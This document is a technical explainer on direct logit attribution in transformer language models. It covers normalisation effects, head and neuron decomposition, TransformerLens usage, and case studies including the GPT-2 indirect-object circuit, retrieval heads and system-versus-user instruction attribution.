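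$$a_c - \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)(L - a_c)$$

The second term is the compensation from rescaling. Rescaling multiplies all the remaining contributions by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same. The formula also holds for a logit difference if $L$ and $a_c$ are measured as differences.

Whether to freeze the normalisation scale or recompute it depends on the question. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues for freezing it. Removing any component makes the normalisation amplify the rest, so an effect measured with a recomputed scale understates what the component supplied. But removing or editing the component produces the recomputed effect, and the contribution computed with a frozen scale can be a poor estimate of it.

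*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured the error from freezing the normalisation. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, it compared the head's frozen contribution to the correct token's logit with the change in that logit after subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the recomputed effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In the paper's fine-tuned version of the model without LayerNorm, the gap was zero, because there is no normalisation to recompute. In a version that kept LayerNorm through similar fine-tuning, it was 58%.

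The 49% figure is for raw logits. Because the compensation is proportional to the rest of the logit, any large amount shared by the logits of all tokens adds to the gap without changing any probability. The gap for logit differences could be quite different. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) reports a milder result for a few neurons in MLP 10 of GPT-2. Its projections left out the final normalisation, and direct effects measured with normalisation differed only in magnitude. It seems reasonable to trust a ranking by frozen contributions more than their exact sizes.

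Some components affect the logits mainly through the LayerNorm divisor, so direct logit attribution misses them almost entirely. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium. They have large output weights but change all the logits by about the same amount, so their contribution to any logit difference is close to zero. Their large outputs still increase the divisor, which shrinks the differences between all the logits and makes the model less confident. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. To find such neurons, an analyst can compute $\sigma/\sigma'$ for each component alongside its contribution.

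### From layers to heads to neurons

The easiest starting point is one term for each attention block and each MLP. With the embedding, a 28-layer model then has 57 terms, which fit on one chart. The analyst can split the blocks with the largest terms into heads or neurons. A block with a small term may also be worth splitting, since large contributions from its heads or neurons may cancel.

The contribution of neuron $n$ is

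$$\frac{a_n\,\big(w_n\cdot(g\odot u_w)\big)}{\sigma}$$

where $a_n$ is its activation and $w_n$ is its column of the MLP's output matrix. With LayerNorm, one first subtracts the mean of $w_n$ from its entries. The factor in the large brackets doesn't depend on the prompt, so it needs computing only once for each target. In many newer models the activation is itself the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, but the formula still works because the output matrix multiplies that product.

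A neuron's fixed weight towards a token differs from its contribution on a particular input. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) gives an example from outside language. Konda trained 50 small two-layer transformers to sort elliptic curves (a type of equation studied in number theory) into two classes, rank 0 and rank 1. The score was the difference between the two classes' logits. Direct logit attribution showed that the second layer's MLP contributed the most, averaging 3.2 times as much as the first layer's MLP and 7.5 times as much as an individual head.

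Konda then examined the 512 neurons of the second MLP in one of these models. The summed contributions of the five neurons with the largest fixed weights towards either class separated the classes no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Adding the next neuron raised it to 0.88. None of the ten neurons with the largest weights was among the 100 whose activations differed most between the classes. A neuron can have a large weight, and even a large contribution, without helping to distinguish two inputs if it contributes about the same amount to both.

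Attribution on a single input also cannot show that a contribution is missing. In Konda's model, a group of 20 neurons added an average of 9.71 to the score for rank 0 when the curve had rank 0, but only 1.19 when it had rank 1. The model therefore classifies a curve as rank 1 mostly by the absence of evidence for rank 0. Someone looking only at rank 1 curves might dismiss these neurons because their contributions are small, but comparing contributions between two contrasting inputs shows their importance.

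We can split a head's contribution further by source position if we hold its attention weights and input normalisation fixed. We can then split each position's part among the earlier components that wrote there. Some writers call these successive splits logit prisms. Each split holds more of the network constant, so the terms become less reliable for predicting what would happen if an earlier component changed.

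### Architectures that need an extra step

GPT-2 and many other models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The procedure still works for these models, but the embedding term tends to raise the logit of repeating the last token, because that token's embedding is also its unembedding vector and the dot product of a vector with itself is positive. Later components have to outweigh this when repetition would be wrong, so a large positive embedding term followed by a large negative term from an early layer may only reflect this correction. Folding the gain into the shared matrix would also change the embeddings, so the analyst should fold it into a copy.

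Some models, such as Google's Gemma 2, normalise the output of each attention block and MLP before adding it to the stream. The vector to save is then the normalised one, since that is what enters the sum. Splitting the block further requires a second frozen scale. If $h_i$ is the output of head $i$ and $g'$ is the gain of the extra RMSNorm, the head's share of what the block writes is

$$\frac{g'\odot h_i}{\text{RMS}\left(\sum_j h_j\right)}$$

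The divisor is the root mean square of the whole block's output. Dividing each head's output by its own root mean square would give shares that don't sum to the block's normalised output. Removing one head would change the divisor and rescale the outputs of all the other heads in the block, even before the final normalisation.

Gemma 2 also limits its logits with a soft cap, replacing each logit $z$ with $s\tanh(z/s)$, where $s$ is the largest size allowed. The cap keeps the tokens in the same order, but the component terms add up to $z$, not to the capped logit. Suppose $s$ is 30 and two tokens have logits of 25 and 20. The cap reduces these to 20.5 and 17.5, so the difference shrinks from 5 to 3. The analyst should split the logits before the cap and check the sum there. Because of the cap, a term of 1 in this logit difference no longer multiplies the odds by $e$. Adding the same amount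 to every logit before the cap also changes the probabilities slightly, which it never does without a cap. If the terms have to add up to the capped difference, the analyst can multiply them all by the ratio of the capped difference to the original one (about 0.6 here), but this is a convention.

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called the router selects the experts and gives each a weight. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output by its weight, and the expert's contribution to the logit is the projection of that product. For a neuron inside the expert, the same weight multiplies the neuron formula above. The weight also multiplies the expert's output bias, if it has one, so the bias term varies from token to token. Unselected experts contribute nothing. This split is exact with the routing held fixed, but a small change earlier in the network can make the router choose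 a different expert, which can change the contributions abruptly.

### TransformerLens and the sum check

The Python library TransformerLens implements most of the procedure, and its *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) contains the functions that do the splitting. Running a model with `run_with_cache` saves its internal vectors. `decompose_resid` then returns the embeddings and the output of every attention block and MLP, while `stack_head_results` returns the output of every head. For the finest split, `get_full_resid_decomposition` returns all the heads, all the neurons, the embeddings and one vector that collects the layer biases. `logit_attrs` takes any of these sets, subtracts the means if the model uses LayerNorm, divides by the saved divisor and projects onto a token's unembedding vector. Given a second token, it computes contributions to the logit difference.

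It doesn't apply the final LayerNorm's gain or add the unembedding bias. To account for the gain, the user should load the model with `fold_ln=True`, which moves the gain into the unembedding matrix and the LayerNorm's bias into the unembedding bias. To check the sum, the user adds up the contributions at the last position, adds the target's unembedding bias and compares the total with the model's logit.

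When the check fails, the size of the gap often identifies the mistake. In the two-dimensional example above, the correct total is 1.980.

| Mistake | Total in the example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the divisor | 7 | Before constants, every token's total is too large by the same factor |
| Dividing each component by its own root mean square | 4.73 | The gap varies with how finely one splits the stream |
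| Leaving out the MLP | 1.13 | The gap equals one component's term and varies with the prompt |

If the unembedding bias is missing, the gap for a given token is the same on every prompt. If a layer's bias is missing, the gap changes from prompt to prompt, but multiplying it by the divisor gives a constant.

Normalising twice is harder to notice. A normalised vector already has a root mean square of 1, so a second RMSNorm only applies the gain again, and if the gain is 1, the result doesn't change. This mistake is easy to make when software returns the last layer's residual stream with the final normalisation already applied.

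The check cannot catch mislabeled terms, because they still add up correctly. The TransformerLens documentation contains a mistake of this kind. Its example is meant to find the attention block that contributes most to " road" after "Why did the chicken cross the". The code computes 70 contributions, for 10 components at 7 positions, and finds the largest. It then uses that term's index in the full list as the index of a component. It prints the attention block of layer 3, but the largest term actually belongs to the token embedding at the sixth position, which isn't the position that predicts " road". Selecting the last position before looking for the largest term avoids the problem. The same documentation warns that keeping track of indexes is the biggest source of bugs in the code.

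### Indirect objects in GPT-2 Small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, an influential early study of components and logit differences, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 Small prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Their main score was the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject, here "John". This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the indirect object. The model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and an average probability of 49%.

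*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model gets only 79.7% of the task's prompts right. The two figures probably differ because, in the more recent one, a prompt counts as right only if the correct name scores higher than every other token, not just the other name.

To find the heads that act directly on the score, Wang and colleagues used path patching instead of projections. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a version of the sentence containing three unrelated names. They kept the other heads' outputs fixed and let the MLPs and normalisations recompute theirs. The measured effect therefore includes the head's influence through later MLPs, which direct logit attribution leaves out. Path patching also compares the head's output with its output on a similar sentence, whereas direct logit attribution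 compares it with an output of zero.

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raised the logit difference (the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both starting from zero). Wang and colleagues named them name mover heads, because they attend to a name and copy it to the output. On average, these heads gave the indirect object 0.59 of their attention. As evidence of the copying, Wang and colleagues projected each head's output onto the names' unembedding vectors. Over 500 examples, the more a head attended to a name, the larger the projection onto that name's vector, with a correlation above 0.81. The projections left out the final LayerNorm, but the correlations were similar when they tried including it.

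They also tested whether the heads copy names in general, by applying each head's value and output matrices to the residual stream at a name's position and computing the resulting logits. The name's logit was among the top five more than 95% of the time for these heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lowered the logit difference. Like name mover heads, they attend to names, but they write the opposite. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name mover heads help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. Keeping the signs in a chart of contributions is useful because absolute values would hide the opposition between the two groups.

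The heads with the largest direct effects are only the last stage of the mechanism. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". These four heads don't have large direct effects themselves, although the name movers' choice depends on them. Wang and colleagues found them by repeating the path patching with the name movers' queries as the destination instead of the logits. They continued backwards in this way to assemble a circuit of 26 heads, or 28 in the conference version of *Interpretability in the Wild*.

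Wang and colleagues also disabled all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences with unrelated names. Surprisingly, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, whose direct effects had been small, now supplied most of the difference. The negative heads lowered it less, and head 10.7 began to raise it. The researchers selected eight of the heads that took over and called them backup name mover heads. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, while the others have more varied attention patterns. The researchers suspect that the backup comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they did not test this.

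The result shows a limit of direct logit attribution unrelated to the frozen scale. The name movers did supply much of the logit difference in the original run, but removing them changed what other heads wrote, which could not be predicted from any split of the original sum.

The 26-head circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's output with an average. But the circuit may be incomplete. They searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart. They also studied the MLPs very little. Disabling any one MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them together made the task impossible.

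Knowing the mechanism helped researchers make the model fail. The circuit detects which name has already appeared twice, so they added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object a second time. The model then ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. Adding another mention of the subject instead did not cause this failure. They concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

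### Why a model uses a word it was told to avoid

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) applies direct logit attribution to whole blocks of a larger model, the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rana asked the model questions with a one-word answer and told it not to use that word. For example, one prompt asks for the capital of France and forbids "Paris". The model chose the most likely token at each step, and Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the answer contained the forbidden word.

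Some words are harder to avoid than others, so Rana first measured how likely the model was to give each answer without the prohibition. The model broke the rule in 5% of sampled answers when that probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher. Rana then compared components on the 903 prompts in this upper group, which included 465 successes and 438 failures. For each layer, Rana projected the attention and MLP outputs onto the unembedding vector of the forbidden word's first token, with the final gain folded in and the scale frozen. The last layer, number 27 counting from zero, contributed the following amounts on average.

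| Outcome | Attention | MLP | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | −1.18 | +9.66 | +8.48 |
| Failure | −0.78 | +12.43 | +11.65 |

In both groups, the MLP raised the forbidden word's logit and attention lowered it. The total was 3.17 higher in failures, and the MLP accounts for 2.77 of that. Without the prohibition, the two groups had nearly identical contributions, so the difference arises from how the model processes the instruction. Attention weights alone would not have revealed this difference, because the forbidden word in the instruction received almost the same share of attention in both groups (0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes).

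Rana defined the groups by whether the model produced the forbidden word, so some difference in the logits was inevitable. The attribution shows where that difference enters the stream. It doesn't establish that the last MLP caused the difference, since that MLP may contribute more in failures only because the earlier blocks give it a different input.

These are also raw logits, so some of the 12.43 may be an increase shared by every token, which would not affect the probabilities. Repeating the calculation against a foil, such as the word the model gives when it obeys, would show how much of the difference between the groups is specific to the forbidden word.

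Rana also tested the layers by intervention on 250 prompts. Replacing one layer's attention output with its value from the run without the prohibition changed the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.10. Replacing the whole residual stream after a late layer had larger effects, up to 0.38 in successes. The 0.38 comes from the last layer, where replacing the stream at the predicting position must reproduce the other run's prediction exactly. It therefore measures how much the prohibition lowered the probability in total and is not evidence about the last layer in particular. Rana did not replace MLP outputs separately, so only the attribution supports the claim that the MLPs matter more than attention.

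Errors in the paper's first version show why it is useful to check sums. In that version, the code for the logit lens applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer, among other errors, and Rana reran every experiment for the corrected version. The new code checks that the attribution terms add up to the final logit and that the logit lens at the last layer matches the model's real output. It runs these checks in 32-bit arithmetic, although the main experiments use a less precise 16-bit format. In that format, processing the same prompt in a different batch changed next-token probabilities by a median of 0.003, and in one case by 0.18. A small mismatch in 16-bit arithmetic may therefore be only rounding, and repeating the check at higher precision will show whether it is.

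## Splitting an attention head's contribution by the position it reads from

An attention head's output is a weighted sum over source positions, so its contribution to a logit is also a sum, with one term for each position. These terms indicate how much of the contribution comes from each position. Attention weights alone are a poor guide to this because they leave out what the head writes from each position.

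### One position through one head

Suppose a head at the predicting position $t$ gives source position $s$ an attention weight $A_{t,s}$. From that position it adds the vector $A_{t,s}W_O W_V\hat{x}_s$ to the stream, where $\hat{x}_s$ is the normalised stream at $s$ when it enters the head's layer. The position's contribution to the logit of token $w$ is the dot product of this vector with the target direction, divided by the saved divisor of the final normalisation:

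$$\phi_s = A_{t,s}\,\frac{(g\odot u_w)\cdot(W_O W_V\hat{x}_s)}{\sigma}$$

The fraction is the contribution per unit of attention. It can be negative even though attention weights never are, so a head may lower a token's logit by attending to a position.

For a long prompt, it is quicker to compute $W_O^\top(g\odot u_w)$ once per head and take its dot product with each position's value vector, which inference software already stores. In models with biases, such as GPT-2, each position also contributes its attention weight times a constant vector. Ferrando and colleagues include this in the position's term. Since the attention weights in GPT-2 add up to one, these contributions sum to the same vector for every prompt, so an analyst can equally well combine them into a single bias term.

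The terms add up exactly to the head's contribution, but only when the attention weights and both normalisation scales are held fixed. Deleting a word from the prompt would also change the attention that every other word receives, so $\phi_s$ does not predict the effect of deleting it.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives an example with two heads that read from the words "Eiffel Tower" when the correct answer is the name "Yuki". The numbers are illustrative, and the middle column follows from the other two.

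| Head | Attention weight | Contribution per unit of attention | Contribution to "Yuki" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | about 0 | about 0 |
| B | 0.08 | 16.25 | 1.3 |

Head A attends almost four times as strongly as head B, but what it writes is orthogonal to the unembedding vector of "Yuki", so ranking the heads by attention would pick the wrong one.

Machine translation allows a test of attention weights against logit contributions, because people can mark which source word each translated word corresponds to. Ferrando and colleagues trained a six-layer German–English model and tested it on 508 sentence pairs that people had aligned by hand. Aligning words by attention weights gave an error rate of 48.6%, while aligning them by each source position's contribution to the logit of the reference word gave 26.0%. In a larger multilingual model, the error rates were 96.4% and 27.3%. Each figure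 is for the best-performing layer.

### One score for each position

Adding the contributions of a position over all heads and layers gives it a single score. Ferrando and colleagues call this the Logit method:

$$\text{Logit}(s) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\phi_s^{l,h}$$

The scores of all the positions add up to the attention blocks' contribution to the logit. They exclude the last position's embedding and all MLP outputs, even when an MLP's output depends on information that attention moved from other positions. The same split works for a logit difference.

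Ferrando and colleagues applied this split to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. In two late layers, some heads read from the indirect object's position and raised the correct name's logit, while others read from the same position and lowered it. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' earlier path-patching results, but the split needs only one run of the model.

But a position's score doesn't measure the contribution of its token alone, because attention mixes information between positions. If a head in a middle layer reads the stream at "upon", the Logit method attributes everything the head reads there to "upon", including information from earlier words.

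### Correcting for mixed positions

Ferrando and colleagues' correction, ALTI-Logit, estimates how much of each stream came from each input token and divides the stream's contribution among the tokens in those proportions. It begins with a matrix $C^l$ for each layer, whose entry $c^l_{i,j}$ is the share of position $i$'s new stream that came from position $j$'s old one. Each row sums to one. The shares come from ALTI, an earlier method that gives a position a larger share the closer the vector it supplies is to the resulting sum.

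Multiplying the matrices of successive layers traces the shares back to the input:

$$M^{l} = C^{l}C^{l-1}\cdots C^{1}$$

The entry $m^{l}_{j,s}$ estimates how much of the stream at position $j$ after layer $l$ came from input token $s$. If $\phi_j^l$ is position $j$'s contribution through all the heads of layer $l$, the corrected score is

$$\text{ALTI-Logit}(s) = \sum_l\sum_j m^{l-1}_{j,s}\,\phi^l_j$$

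In Ferrando and colleagues' example, the predicted word is "time". In one layer, the streams at the second and third positions contribute 10 and 4 to its logit. The word "upon" accounts for half of the second stream and a quarter of the third, so in this layer it receives 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6. The other 8 goes to the remaining words in those streams. The Logit method instead assigns all 10 to the word at the second position.

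The correction preserves the total because the shares add up to one, but the way it divides the total is a convention. Each share describes a whole stream, while a head reads only part of it. If half of a stream came from "upon", the part a head turns into support for "time" could still have come entirely from another word. The shares are also the same for every target token. A more detailed method would carry a separate vector for each input token through the network, which would also require a rule for the MLPs.

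To test both methods, Ferrando and colleagues used sentences in which a grammatical rule identifies the word that should decide the prediction. They ranked the context words by score and recorded the inverse of the rank of the highest-ranked word that counted as evidence. The average is 1 if the evidence always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. The table gives some results for GPT-2 Small, with the average distance in tokens between the evidence and the prediction.

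| Evidence | Distance | Logit | ALTI-Logit | Erasure | Gradient norm | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, for the final name | 14.9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.865 | 0.860 | 0.245 |
| Subject, for a distant verb | 16.4 | 0.454 | 0.566 | 0.371 | 0.433 | 0.249 |
| "This" or "these", for a noun after an adjective | 2.1 | 0.951 | 0.807 | 0.610 | 0.263 | 0.397 |
| Main verb, for the noun after "by the" | 3.3 | 0.386 | 0.499 | 0.492 | 0.751 | 0.381 |
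| "Even", for "also" and not "ever" | 3.2 | 0.445 | 0.417 | 0.663 | 0.785 | 0.599 |

Ferrando and colleagues conclude that their methods agree with the evidence consistently better than erasure and gradients do, but this is true of most of their datasets, not all. The gradient norm did best on the last two datasets in the table, and on the last one, both Logit and ALTI-Logit did worse than random scores.

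The correction helps most when the evidence is far from the predicted word. ALTI-Logit beat Logit on all five sets of subject–verb sentences, in both GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL, but Logit did better on all four sets that tested agreement between a noun and its determiner, such as "this". In two of those four sets, the determiner comes immediately before the noun, so the model predicts the noun from the determiner's position. The stream at that position has collected information from the whole sentence, and the correction probably assigns too much of that stream's contribution to other words.

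These tests measure agreement with a grammarian's view of what should matter, but a model may use other clues. Ferrando and colleagues removed two sets of sentences because a word like "many" shows that the subject is plural just as well as the noun does. Still, they found that GPT-2 XL was more likely to prefer the ungrammatical word when the evidence contributed little to the logit difference. They recommend the method as a debugging tool alongside others.

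### Finding the heads that retrieve an answer

Contributions by position can also help identify heads with a particular function, such as retrieval heads, which find relevant information in a long text and bring it to the position where the model is generating its answer. In a test by Wu and colleagues, a head scores when the token it attends to most is in the relevant passage and matches the token the model generates. This works for heads that copy, but when Gema and colleagues applied the test to questions that require some interpretation, the top head's score fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

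Their alternative, Logit-Contribution Scoring or LOCOS, credits a head for supporting the answer by reading the relevant passage. They used NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides a short statement, the needle, in a long text and asks a question whose wording doesn't match it. For a needle of $n$ tokens in a context of $N$, a head's score at one answer token is

$$\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{needle}}\phi_s \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{s\,\notin\,\text{needle}}\phi_s$$

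The second term is the average contribution from a stretch of the remaining text as long as the needle. Subtracting it removes any support that the head gives the answer regardless of where it reads. Gema and colleagues average the score over all correct answer tokens in the trials that the model answers well enough.

In an illustrative example, a 12-token needle in a context of 3,000 tokens contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki" through one head. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens. The head's LOCOS score is the difference between 4.7 and 0.23, or about 4.5. A high score therefore means that the needle is unusually influential for its length, but most of the head's contribution may still come from the rest of the text, as it does here.

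LOCOS leaves the final RMSNorm out of $\phi_s$. Gema and colleagues argue that this doesn't change how heads rank at a given step. They are right about the divisor, but the gain multiplies each entry separately, so omitting it can change the ranking unless it is folded into the unembedding vectors.

### Removing the selected heads

Gema and colleagues scored the heads of six models: Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion) and OLMo 3.1 (32 billion). They then disabled the highest-scoring heads and tested each model on 800 new NoLiMa questions. To disable a head, they replaced its query with a fixed average, so the head still wrote to the stream but attended roughly equally to all the positions it could read from. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the correct one.

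| Heads disabled in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| 50 chosen by LOCOS | 0.000 |
| 50 chosen by needle contrast, using attention only | 0.148 |
| 50 chosen by Wu and colleagues' test on copying questions | 0.292 |
| 50 chosen by Wu and colleagues' test on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Disabling up to 50 random heads left ROUGE-L between 0.358 and 0.402. Disabling only the top five LOCOS heads reduced it to 0.321. With the top 50 LOCOS heads disabled, ROUGE-L was close to zero in five of the six models and below 0.1 in the other, Qwen3-32B.

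The attention-only row is a control that replaces $\phi_s$ in the LOCOS formula with the attention weight and changes nothing else. Its result of 0.148 is about halfway between LOCOS and the best of the older tests, so roughly half of the improvement in Qwen3-8B comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text, and the other half comes from measuring what the heads write. LOCOS also did clearly better than this control on Qwen3-32B (0.077 against 0.346) and Gemma-3-12B, but the two did about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo.

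LOCOS selects heads that support the answer's logit, so disabling them might worsen the answer even if they retrieve nothing. To control for this, Gema and colleagues disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as supporting the answer mainly from outside the needle. ROUGE-L stayed near its original level.

This control is weaker than they suggest. As they acknowledge in an appendix, a head also gets a negative score when it reads the needle and lowers the answer's logit. Disabling such a head should not hurt. In a context like the one in their example, if the needle contributed nothing, a score of −1 would require the rest of the text to contribute 249. Many strongly negative heads therefore probably work against the answer, and disabling heads of that kind cannot test the objection.

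There is better evidence that the heads are specific to retrieval. With the same heads disabled, the models could still match cities to countries, answer questions about well-known facts and do simple arithmetic nearly as well as before. For each method, Gema and colleagues subtracted the relative loss on these tasks from the relative loss on NoLiMa, and LOCOS had the largest difference in all six models. But disabling the heads also damaged plain copying from the text in five of the six models, though less severely, so the heads are not specific to questions that need interpretation. This makes sense because LOCOS adds up contributions over the whole needle, so a head that copies a name and a head that infers it from a landmark can both score highly.

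The results carried over only partly to other tasks. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 heads reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which involves tracking an object through a story. Disabling the LOCOS heads did the most damage in six of twelve cases (six models on two benchmarks). On MuSiQue, disabling the heads from Wu and colleagues' test did more damage in both Gemma models and OLMo.

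### Gemma-3-27B and the limits of the direct path

In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only control worked better than LOCOS. Disabling 20 heads chosen by the control reduced ROUGE-L to 0.118, while disabling 20 chosen by LOCOS left it at 0.369. Gema and colleagues considered whether LOCOS did worse because $\phi_s$ measures only the direct path from a head to the logits, leaving out what later heads and MLPs do with the head's output.

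To correct for some of this, they used the tuned lens, a linear map trained for each layer to predict the model's final output from that layer's stream. This closed much of the gap when they disabled many heads, but when they disabled only a few, it led to less damage than ordinary LOCOS. The direct path is therefore at best a partial explanation. Another possible cause is that Gemma 3, like Gemma 2, normalises each attention block's output before adding it to the stream. The LOCOS formula omits this step, which could distort comparisons between heads in different layers, but Gema and colleagues don't examine this.

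A direct-path score also tends to favour late layers, where few components remain to alter a head's output. In the Qwen3 models, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads are all in the last quarter of the layers. Gema and colleagues checked this in two models by copying one head's output at a time from a run with the needle into a run with the needle removed or scrambled. This method includes indirect effects, and most of its top heads were also in late layers.

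The two methods mostly selected different heads, though. Their top-ten lists shared only two heads for Qwen3-8B and three for Gemma-3-12B. LOCOS also selected several heads in the first layer of Gemma-3-12B that the copying method did not. These heads' apparent support for the answer may never reach the output, or other heads may compensate when only one changes. Gema and colleagues conclude that one should treat the top LOCOS heads as important collectively, without assuming that each is important by itself. Copying outputs takes an extra run for every head on every prompt, so LOCOS remains useful for choosing candidates with less compute.

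LOCOS requires knowing which passage is relevant. If the rest of the text also contains information about the answer, the subtracted term grows, and heads that gather evidence from many places get low scores.

### System instructions against user instructions

An analyst can add up contributions over any stretch of text, including the separate messages in a chat prompt. Developers want a model to follow the system message, which sets its rules, when a user's message contradicts it. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) compared the two messages' contributions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using contradictory constraints, such as a system message that asks for at least ten sentences and a user message that asks for fewer than five. Zeng summed how much each constraint's tokens contributed to the logit of the first output token, over all heads and layers, then divided each sum by the total for both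 constraints to get that constraint's share.

The system constraint had at least as large a share as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts. Zeng repeated the comparison with both constraints in the user's message, attributing one to a majority of people and the other to a minority. The majority's constraint had at least as large a share as the minority's in 71.0% of prompts. The model often ignores system messages but tends to go along with a claimed consensus, which matches this pattern.

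The two constraints' contributions had opposite signs in 25.6% of the system–user prompts and 16.4% of the consensus prompts. Zeng calls this conflict detection, though it means only that one text raised the first token's logit and the other lowered it. Among these cases, the system constraint raised the logit in 10.9% of the system–user prompts, while the majority's constraint raised it in 71.7% of the consensus prompts.

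But a constraint can have a positive share even when it lowered the logit. For example, if the system text contributes 1 and the user text −3, the total is −2, so their shares are −0.5 and 1.5. Comparing the two sums directly avoids this problem.

Mixing between positions also biases the comparison. The user's message comes after the system message, so its positions can hold information from the system message, but not the reverse. Some of what Zeng counts as the user's contribution may have come from the system text. The first output token is also a limited target, because you can tell little from an opening word like "The" about how many sentences will follow.

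*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns the comparison into an intervention called V-Steer. It runs the prompt once and finds the heads through which the user constraint contributes more to the most likely first token than the system constraint does. In those heads, it multiplies the stored value vectors of the system constraint by 3.5 and those of the user constraint by 0.25. The model then generates its answer from the edited values. A head's output is linear in its value vectors, so the edit scales only the terms from the chosen positions. Changing the attention weights would affect every position, because the weights must add up to one.

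In one test, V-Steer raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system constraint from 6.8% to 83.5%. In a similar test, adding a sentence telling the model it must always follow the constraint raised the rate only from 6.6% to 10.8%. The added sentence also barely changed the pattern of heads favouring the user's text.

Editing every head worked as well as editing the selected ones, at 83.9%, so V-Steer's success is not strong evidence that the attribution finds the right heads. Selecting heads did make outputs less likely to degenerate into repetition, which happened in 0.02% of cases, compared with 0.29% when Zeng and colleagues edited every head. Even with selected heads, scaling down a whole user message hurts performance on the task, because the message usually contains the task as well as the constraint. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 57.6%.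 With gentler scaling, accuracy was 64.2%, and the model still followed the system constraint 60.6% of the time.

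## Splitting a prediction by input token

Ferrando and colleagues deal with mixed positions by estimating each input token's share of the stream. Oh and Schuler instead keep each token's contribution separate from the start. At every position and layer, they store one vector for each input token so far, plus a bias vector for anything they can't assign to a token. These vectors always add up to the model's true stream, so after the last layer every input token has its own term in every logit.

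### Carrying the vectors through a layer

Let $x_{t,k}$ be the part of the stream at position $t$ that comes from input token $k$, and let $\beta_t$ be the bias vector there. At every layer,

$$x_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} x_{t,k} + \beta_t$$

Before the first layer, $x_{t,t}$ is the embedding of token $t$, including its position vector if the model adds one. The other vectors at that position and $\beta_t$ are zero. The vectors then go through the same steps as the stream.

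**Normalisation.** LayerNorm centres each vector by subtracting the mean of its entries, shown with a bar, and divides it by $\sigma_t$, the standard deviation of the whole stream at that position:

$$\hat{x}_{t,k} = \frac{x_{t,k}-\bar{x}_{t,k}}{\sigma_t}\odot g \qquad\quad \hat{\beta}_t = \frac{\beta_t-\bar{\beta}_t}{\sigma_t}\odot g + b$$

All the vectors at a position are divided by the same scale, as in direct logit attribution, but here the scale is frozen at every normalisation in the network. The learned bias $b$ is added to the bias vector.

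**Attention.** Each head uses the attention weights from the actual run and moves every token's vectors separately:

$$h_{t,k} = W_O\sum_{s=k}^{t} A_{t,s}\,W_V\,\hat{x}_{s,k}$$

If the residual stream at "Potter" already contains information from "Harry", a head's output from reading that position splits into one vector for "Potter" and another for "Harry". The same formula applies to the bias vectors, and the attention block's own biases are added to them.

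**MLP.** The activation function $\phi$ is nonlinear, so applying it to each token's share of a neuron's input would give outputs that don't add up to the right total. Oh and Schuler therefore replace the curve, separately for each neuron, with its tangent line at the neuron's actual pre-activation $y$ (its input before the activation function). The tangent has slope $\phi'(y)$ and intercept $\phi(y)-y\,\phi'(y)$, and at $y$ it gives exactly the neuron's true output. Each token's vector goes through the slopes alone:

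$$m_{t,k} = W_{out}\big(\phi'(y_t)\odot W_{in}\hat{x}_{t,k}\big)$$

The term $\beta_t$ includes the intercepts and the MLP's biases. After each block, the residual connection adds a token's new vector to its previous one.

For example, suppose token A contributes 1.5 to a GELU neuron's pre-activation and token B contributes −0.5, for a total of 1. The neuron's output is 0.841, and the tangent at 1 has slope 1.083 and intercept −0.242.

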